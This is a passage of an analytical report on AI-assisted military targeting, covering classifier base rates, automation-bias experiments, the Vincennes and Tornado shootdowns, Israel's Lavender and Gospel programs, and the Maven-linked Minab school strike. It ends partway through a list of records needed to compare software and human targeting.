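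A lower score would be less dangerous if the software's confidence fell with its accuracy. In 2021 the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to recognise a single missile from a slanting angle. *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, from HotHardware, reports that the program was then tested on finding several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its success at 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The strike threshold in the earlier launcher example was also 0.90, so a commander who trusted this program would have thought a target met the threshold when the chance of being right was about one in four.

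### Tanks and people

A tank's shape usually shows that it is a military object, but a person's status depends on their role and what they are doing. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Ramos describes a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier who has just surrendered still wears his uniform, but attacking him is now illegal. Better cameras help with some of these cases, but they can't show whom a man takes orders from.

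Software that rates people as possible fighters has to rely on indirect signs, such as the phone records Skynet reportedly used, and developers have trouble checking its results. When a model identifies tanks, anyone who knows tanks can check its answer against the photograph. To train a model to identify fighters, developers need a list of known fighters, which usually comes from earlier intelligence work. If analysts wrongly listed a taxi driver who often carried militants, the model will learn to classify people with similar habits as fighters, and tests that use the analysts' list will count this mistake as correct.

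Even a very good classifier runs into a problem of numbers when fighters are rare. Suppose 100,000 people live in a city and 3,000 of them are fighters. A classifier catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in the city | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 2,700 | 970 | 3,670 |
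| Not flagged | 300 | 96,030 | 96,330 |

The classifier correctly classifies 98.7 percent of the population, yet 26 percent of the people it flags are civilians. If there were only 300 fighters in the city, the same software would flag 270 of them and 997 civilians, so 79 percent of those flagged would be civilians. A supplier could truthfully advertise 98.7 percent accuracy, or a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and a commander could easily take either figure to mean that nearly everyone on the list is a fighter. An error rate of about 10 percent, as reported for Lavender, is equally hard to interpret without knowing which group it is a percentage of.

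The same arithmetic favours machines when targets are common. In a column of 90 tanks and ten civilian lorries, a classifier with those error rates would flag 81 tanks and, nine times out of ten, no lorries.

To reduce the civilian share of the flagged group in the first city to 5 percent, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.15 percent. The force could instead run a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both checks would flag about 2,430 fighters and ten civilians. But the two checks may well make the same mistakes, as Ramos's sources may have done. A fighter's brother phones him, visits him and travels with him, so the brother will look suspicious in both the phone records and the drone footage.

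These numbers apply to human analysts too, but analysts usually start from a tip or a captured document rather than from the whole population, so a larger share of the people they consider are fighters. Software that screens everyone lacks that advantage, so a force that adopts it could mistakenly identify more civilians as targets even if the software judged individual cases better than its analysts did.

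### Which targets and where

The case for machine identification is strongest at sea and in the air, when few civilians are present. This is partly because the setting makes the task easier. Manson describes a plan in which US forces would give civilian ships time to leave a section of sea, then treat everything still there as hostile. The algorithm would only need to detect a ship, not identify it. The plan depends on all civilians having left, but they may still be present during combat, as they were when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for a military aircraft.

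On land, the best models recognise most uncamouflaged vehicles in clear pictures. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Nobody has shown that the software beats a trained analyst looking at the same picture, but it can process far more pictures, which helps when nobody would otherwise look at them. Scores fall for vehicles under netting, in snow or in a ruined street. They are then good enough to justify using software to suggest where to look, but too low to justify letting it fire by itself. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US was developing.

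The published tests above concern vehicles and drones, so they do not support the claim that software can tell fighters from civilians better than people can. People's poor record on that task does not show that software is better at it.

A member of the Maven team who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A military could test this claim by giving people and software the same cases, with the same sensor data and time limit, and comparing their answers with the correct ones. The test would count missed targets and false alarms separately, and include weather, camouflage and deception that neither the people nor the software had seen in training. Testing people and software together would also show whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

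A test that replayed only disasters such as Kabul and Kunduz would favour the software, because people got every one of those cases wrong. The test also needs the thousands of uneventful hours in which soldiers watched a farmer and rightly left him alone. It has to be large because, by the usual statistical standards, telling a false-alarm rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes roughly 2,000 civilian cases. The Dutch camouflage test had 303 pictures in total. To establish the correct answers for vehicles, the organisers can record what they parked where. For people, they could hire actors to live in a mock village for several weeks, with some secretly playing fighters, and see whom the analysts and the software pick out.

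## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Human review lowers the share of mistaken strikes only if reviewers reject bad nominations at a higher rate than good ones. The main experiments used cadets, students and members of the public rather than officers who approve strikes. Evidence from real operations comes from official inquiries into two accidents in which crews had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

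### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets' answers with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, who did the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers picked people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

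Participants first learned three features that distinguish the two sides' aircraft (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) and did five practice rounds. They then did ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants answered, saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

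Kahn and colleagues counted a case of automation bias whenever a participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to answer the question. Cadets made this mistake in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

Both percentages are lower than the rate at which people accepted bad advice, because the 516 trials appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, which comes to roughly 520 such trials for the whole group.

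Kahn and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 870 trials, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong. They adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it. Cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of these trials (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These are the relevant figures for a planner estimating how often a reviewer will accept bad advice. They may still be too low, because they seem to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one and who therefore had nothing to change.

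The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. But they counted every failure to switch answers after correct advice, apparently including cases in which the participant's first answer was already correct. A cadet who answers "hostile", sees the AI agree and keeps her answer has not rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers reject good advice.

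The cadets fell for wrong advice less often than the public, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, though they did not test this. Overall, cadets also changed their answers only about half as often as the public, which would itself reduce how often they changed to a wrong one. In practice, they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice. However, neither practice scores nor experience with AI predicted errors in the regression, which leaves training, the way West Point selects its students, and other differences between the groups as possible explanations.

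Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, and whether it was a person or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible if the description is honest. In the experiment, however, sources described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. A supplier who exaggerated its testing could mislead careful reviewers in the same way.

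The cadets were also students earning a small course bonus, not officers in a war. The three years between the surveys may matter too, although Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a tail shape does not depend on knowing about technology. Finally, the experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer might not look for a school beside the target because the software marked none.

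### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people gave in to bad advice much more often. In each trial, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

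When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and in 67.3 percent in the second, which had 423 people online. The robot disagreed at random, and because participants' first answers were usually right, its disagreement was usually wrong. In trials where it disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, which is worse than chance. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes.

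Participants did not give in to the robot blindly. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66 percent confident in it on average, compared with about 49 percent for those who reversed. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is the safer tendency.

The gap between 8 percent at West Point and 58 or 67 percent here is partly due to Holbrook and colleagues counting only trials in which the robot disagreed. Another likely reason is that the West Point pictures contained the answer, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of something that had flashed past. An officer who can examine the drone footage is in the same position as the West Point participants, while one who sees a name and a score, with no access to the phone records behind them, is closer to Holbrook's. As far as these studies show, no experiment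 with military reviewers has yet varied only their access to the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure and that their participants had no relevant expertise.

People may be warier when the advice is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethical decisions, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. But these comments show how participants saw their own behavior, which may differ from what they did. Holbrook's participants might also have denied following the robot blindly, since they rated it as intelligent and changed their minds partly for that reason.

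### Whether people and machines do better together

Even a reviewer who resists bad advice may not improve on the machine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks such as diagnosing illness and spotting fake reviews. To compare tests scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

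People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. This second gap was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a nomination.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was 73 percent accurate on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to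 overrule the machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

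The 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people gained more when the AI's output came with an explanation. This does not show that they did better than the AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. That fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's proposal to divide a decision between people and AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies do not establish causes.

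It is uncertain which half of this evidence applies to targeting. If analysts recognise camouflaged launchers better than software does, the bird pictures are the closer parallel and review should help. If software is better, a reviewer could lower overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also counts killing a driver by mistake and missing a launcher as equal errors, so it is the wrong measure for a planner who thinks the first is much worse.

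### The Vincennes and the Tornado

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

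The official inquiry does not support that account. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He adds that the sensors gave no clear sign that the airliner was not an F-14 fighter. A crew member had labelled it an F-14 after his equipment briefly showed a military transponder code. The code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the shared civilian and military airfield where the airliner had taken off.

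Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing the whole time, to about 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away. But in the last minute a crew member repeatedly announced that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the screen in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than a minute to make the final decision. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

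Navy medical staff told the inquiry that stress and "scenario fulfillment", the habit that Arkin hopes robots will lack, could explain the false reports. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last false report may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired had he relied only on the ship's system. The armed forces investigated themselves and cleared the captain, but the recorded altitudes do not depend on anyone's opinion.

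In March 2003, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait believed their system's mistaken classification and shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The system's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

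The crew had about a minute. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught them more about generic threats than about recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

They also had little to check the classification against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it did not answer the battery's signal. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

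The crew followed their rules of engagement and their training, so this was not simply automation bias. Kahn and colleagues likewise blame the organisation, not the operator, when its procedures require too much trust in a machine. More trust in the equipment might have saved the airliner, but less might have saved the Tornado. Useful evidence existed in both cases, but the officer advising the captain of the Vincennes passed on the false reports without checking it, and the crew in Kuwait couldn't reach it.

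### What a review changes

A simple model shows how much a review can achieve. Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong. The reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the valid ones. Fifty wrong strikes go ahead instead of 100, and the force loses 90 valid strikes. (The figures are invented, since no study gives these rates for real targeting staff.)

The reviewer has made the force less accurate overall. Without her, 900 of the 1,000 decisions would have been right, and with her only 860 are. Vaccaro and colleagues found this kind of loss, but the review has also halved the number of wrong strikes. Because it prevents 50 wrong strikes and loses 90 valid ones, the review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a correct one is good. At the nine-to-one ratio from the launcher example, the net value of the campaign rises from zero to 360.

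Human review is worth less as the machine improves. If only ten of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, the same reviewer stops five wrong strikes and blocks 99 valid ones, so her review is justified only if a wrong strike is at least about 20 times as bad as a blocked valid one. She may also catch fewer than half of the wrong nominations, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with an erratic one. If 300 nominations are wrong, as might happen with camouflaged vehicles, she stops 150 wrong strikes and blocks 70 valid ones.

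Often the reviewer can't see what the machine got wrong, although the discussion so far assumes she can. An intelligence file may say that militants use a house they left last month. If the software nominates the house based on that file, and the reviewer checks the nomination against the same file, she will find no discrepancy. She will therefore reject such nominations no more often than valid ones, which she rejects 10 percent of the time.

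| | No review | Reviewer has separate evidence | 80 of the 100 errors are in shared data | All 100 errors are in shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 50 | 82 | 90 |
| Valid strikes | 900 | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 5.8% | 9.2% | 10% |

In the last column, the review has the same effect as discarding one nomination in ten at random, so it reduces wrong strikes only by reducing the total number of strikes. A second or third reviewer with the same file would not help, however careful they were.

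Reviewers may also miss a mistake when they share an assumption built into the machine or rely on the same data. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of software that identifies threats by the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and a reviewer who also finds the movement suspicious is unlikely to notice the mistake. The Patriot crew relied on the same radar track and missing transponder signal as their computer, so their approval added almost nothing to its classification.

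### How long a review can take

Finding separate evidence takes time. US forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 strikes in a day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per strike, or between about 58 and 96 minutes at the later pace of 300 to 500 strikes a day.

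These are averages, and nobody has published how long the reviews took. Staff may have checked many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. Reports that reviews in Gaza lasted only seconds are disputed, and Kahn and colleagues think they were probably wrong.

In practice, nominations also arrive unevenly. If half of a day's 1,000 nominations arrive within four hours, 20 teams have under ten minutes for each. Reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject. In the model above, they approve 860 of every 1,000, so a force that wants 1,000 strikes has to review about 1,160 nominations, which cuts the time for each from 29 minutes to about 25.

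In twenty-nine minutes, a reviewer can compare a building with the no-strike list, look at recent footage and ask another unit what it can see, but can't learn who lives there. In Kabul, eight hours of watching one man did not correct the original mistake. More time helps if reviewers use it to look for evidence that could prove the nomination wrong.

Adding teams helps only as far as the commander delegates the decision. If 20 teams each spend 29 minutes on a target but one officer must personally approve every strike, that officer still has 86 seconds for each and relies on the teams to report anything that might make him refuse.

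## What happened to civilians in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used AI to help find targets, while people kept the authority to approve strikes. Both campaigns killed many civilians, so critics often cite them as proof of what AI-assisted targeting leads to. The evidence shows fairly well how some of those civilians died, and in several cases people made the decisive mistakes and choices, but it doesn't establish whether AI raised or lowered the number of deaths.

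### What Israeli officers described

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes from +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to them anonymously. The outlets shared the testimony with the Guardian, so the newspaper's articles don't confirm it independently.

The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to an armed group. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targets directorate, made up of hundreds of soldiers and their software, produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The American broadcaster NPR put the Gospel's own share at about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war.

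Lavender rates people. The officers said it had at one point linked 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The military reportedly approved it for wide use after checking a sample of names and finding 90 percent correct. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspected militants until they went home. An Israeli official told +972 that the military bombed them there "as a first option", because a family's home was much easier to hit.

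If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. The real figure could be higher, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting, so a man with a genuine link to it could be a clerk. If the checkers accepted any link to Hamas, they would have missed civilians listed as fighters, the mistakes that matter most under the duty of distinction.

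One of the officers said he spent 20 seconds reviewing each target "at this stage" and had "zero added-value as a human". According to +972's sources, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

Israel's military rejects much of this. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports that reviews lasted seconds.

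Both sides may be partly right, because the 20 seconds covers only one officer's work at one stage. The Guardian reported that each target's file also included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill, so somebody had done other work on the case. But a directive is not evidence that analysts followed it, and Israel has not published logs showing who opened which file and for how long.

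### Error, thin review and permissive limits

The deaths the officers described could have come from three failures: the software named the wrong man, the reviewer missed the error, or commanders permitted a strike they expected to kill a family along with the right man.

Some evidence points to machine error. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that studied the 2021 war, reported that the Gospel had data on targets but lacked data on what was not a target, because analysts had thrown away the cases they examined and rejected. Software trained this way has little chance to learn what a harmless building looks like. An official of the institute hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

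People set the permissive limits and chose the weapons, so a rule that a person must approve every strike would not have changed either. An official who worked on operations in earlier wars told the Guardian that Israel had not usually bombed the homes of junior Hamas members then. He believed that rank no longer mattered after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 said that the air force typically used unguided bombs on low-ranking men and destroyed whole houses. One said that nobody wanted to waste scarce, expensive bombs on unimportant people.

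To illustrate the proportions with invented numbers, suppose a force bombs 1,000 men at home, including 100 civilians whom the software listed by mistake, and each strike also kills five bystanders.

| | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 5,100 |
| Reviewers stop half of the mistaken strikes | 4,800 |
| The software never lists the wrong man | 4,500 |
| Each strike kills one bystander instead of five | 1,100 |

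In this example, perfect software would save 600 people, while waiting until families had left or using smaller bombs would save 4,000. Perfect software would save more people than those measures in a force that allowed almost no bystander deaths but had an inaccurate target list. For Gaza, however, the example supports Lindsay's view that lax rules of engagement did more harm than automation bias, if the officers described the thresholds correctly.

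However, the software may have made the limits more deadly. Permission to kill 15 civilians for each junior militant allows far more deaths when a program has listed 37,000 men than when analysts can name only 50. Israel's air force had run out of targets in the wars of 2014 and 2021. By mid-December 2023, the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, at more than double the daily rate of 2021. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets came from the Gospel or Lavender. Without these programs, Israel might have bombed less, or it might have bombed the same places twice, as the +972 journalist Yuval Abraham says it did when it previously ran short of targets.

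Israel also used software meant to spare civilians. A senior military source described an algorithm that estimates how many people remain in a building after an evacuation and shows the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the estimate very accurate. If so, it could save lives by helping officers decide when to wait. The number of lives saved again depends on the threshold for civilian deaths, because an officer allowed to accept 20 deaths will strike whether the estimate is 8 or 12.

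### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days they attacked far more sites than in any recent campaign by either country, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties.

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority (cited in The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information and that people still decided what to attack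 and when.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT, a California television station.

The Trump administration at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had reportedly found that the United States carried out the attack. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but by mid-October the Pentagon had not released a report. Public knowledge of the findings comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, above all to Bloomberg,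 which published a long investigation in September.

The mistake began with an outdated record in the main US targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a military facility. The land had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But satellite images showed that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth showed a play area as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

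Intelligence officers are expected to check old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. That check should have caught the error. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, while Iran's naval forces, to which the site supposedly belonged, were a low priority.

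Bloomberg's sources also blamed haste and missing staff. The order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to complete the target list, and work that once took hours took minutes with Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials said nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are, reviewed the site before the attack.

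The officials also listed over-reliance on AI as a cause, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence and it did not do so for the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. After the strike, however, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

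People had classified the site years earlier, others failed to update the record, and staff then trusted software to do a check that its maker says it was not meant to do. The reporting doesn't suggest that Maven itself mistook the school for a barracks. The staff's trust in the software was an unusual form of automation bias, because they relied on it for a warning it may never have been able to give. The failure also resembles the case in which reviewers check a nomination against the same faulty file that produced it and find nothing wrong.

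It is less certain that the school would have survived without Maven. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because official databases still listed the embassy at its old address, an error nobody attributed to AI. On the other hand, staff who spent hours on each target might have looked at a recent satellite image. At half an hour per target, checking the first day's 1,000 or so targets would have taken 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. The military could have made time for this before the war even with Maven, since Washington helped to choose the start date, but Maven probably made commanders more confident that they could skip the check.

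The legal findings don't depend on AI either. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

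Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The strike on Minab fits that warning because people approved it. But the witnesses were discussing AI targeting in general, and their testimony does not establish how much Maven contributed to this attack.

### The 2024 strikes in Iraq

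Sometimes the military can't establish whether AI played a part in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

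Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the US military concluded in a late 2024 report that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", and confirmed one in July 2025. An American general sent the family a condolence letter. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been at fault, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

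These two answers are hard to reconcile. If nobody can tell which strikes used AI, an investigation that found no sign of it proves very little. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. An assessor checking whether civilians died may never ask what first drew attention to the target.

Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Airwars says those conditions include desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change how the land looks. Developers have changed the software since, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in Iran. They also don't show that Maven misidentified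 the car. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander at a correctly identified target, in which case the important decision was to strike while he stood beside it.

### Who counts the dead

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce, investigate and record civilian harm. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog. A shared database of civilian harm was due to start operating that October. Then officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped paying for the database and many of the programme's specialists left.

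The watchdog found that the programme had slow hiring and poor guidance before the cuts, and the programme's steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. But the watchdog warned that the department might now be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary responsible for the policy said that reviews were under way and did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

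Senior officers had opposed abolition on military grounds. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that when Hegseth polled the top commanders in early 2025, none supported ending the programme. Nine chose an option that would cut staff by 65 percent but keep the work going, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned, a year before Minab, that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the programme.

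The effect on record-keeping was severe. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Cooper said that his command's team had gone from ten people to one. In May 2026, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, he told Congress that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. He also said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have supported this work.

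The British government also keeps poor records, as Overton complains. For years its Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. As Britain connects its sensors and weapons through the planned Digital Targeting Web, it will have almost no earlier figures to compare the results with.

While the Pentagon cut its specialists, the centre that remained was building AI tools for the same work. It used Maven to build a fuller picture of where civilians live and what they depend on, which a defence official called a "better layer of protection". In an Army exercise, another AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent, and several more units have asked for it.

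This is the best American evidence that AI could reduce civilian harm. If the faster assessments are as good as the old ones, one person could produce as many as 33 people did before, which would more than replace the team that Central Command lost. The checks that Palantir added after Minab are also promising, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. But the 97 percent figure measures time saved in an exercise, and an assessment protects people only if someone reads it before the strike. Nobody has published a comparison of civilian harm with and without these tools.

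### Why the death tolls don't isolate AI

To measure AI's effect on civilian deaths, a researcher would need to know how many civilians would have died without it. Comparing the war in Gaza with Israel's earlier wars there would not isolate that effect, because after 7 October 2023 Israel also changed its rules on whom it could bomb and how many bystanders it could kill, sent a large ground force into crowded cities, and fought for much longer. Each of these changes could raise the death toll by itself. Israel also used AI outside the three famous programs. Haaretz reported in 2026, from internal military documents, that Israeli drones over Gaza carried software that classified targets during flight.

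The effect of AI is also hard to isolate in Iran. The United States had never fought a comparable air campaign there, and it went to war with Maven, a very high tempo and a reduced civilian-protection staff all at the same time. In Yemen, in the spring of 2025, the year before the Iran war, Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from US strikes in 52 days, about as many as in the previous 23 years of US attacks there. That increase is as consistent with more bombing and looser limits as with any effect of software.

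The death counts are uncertain. Gaza's health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians in its totals, which Israel disputes. The World Health Organization put the number of dead in Iran at 3,375 before the ceasefire broke down in July, but a total doesn't show who died in mistaken strikes and who died next to real targets. Finding that out requires investigating each strike.

### Records that would settle it

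A better comparison would be within one war, between targets that software proposed and targets that people found, under the same rules and in similar places. It would require these records for each strike:

- whether a person or a program first proposed the target, with the software version and any score it gave;
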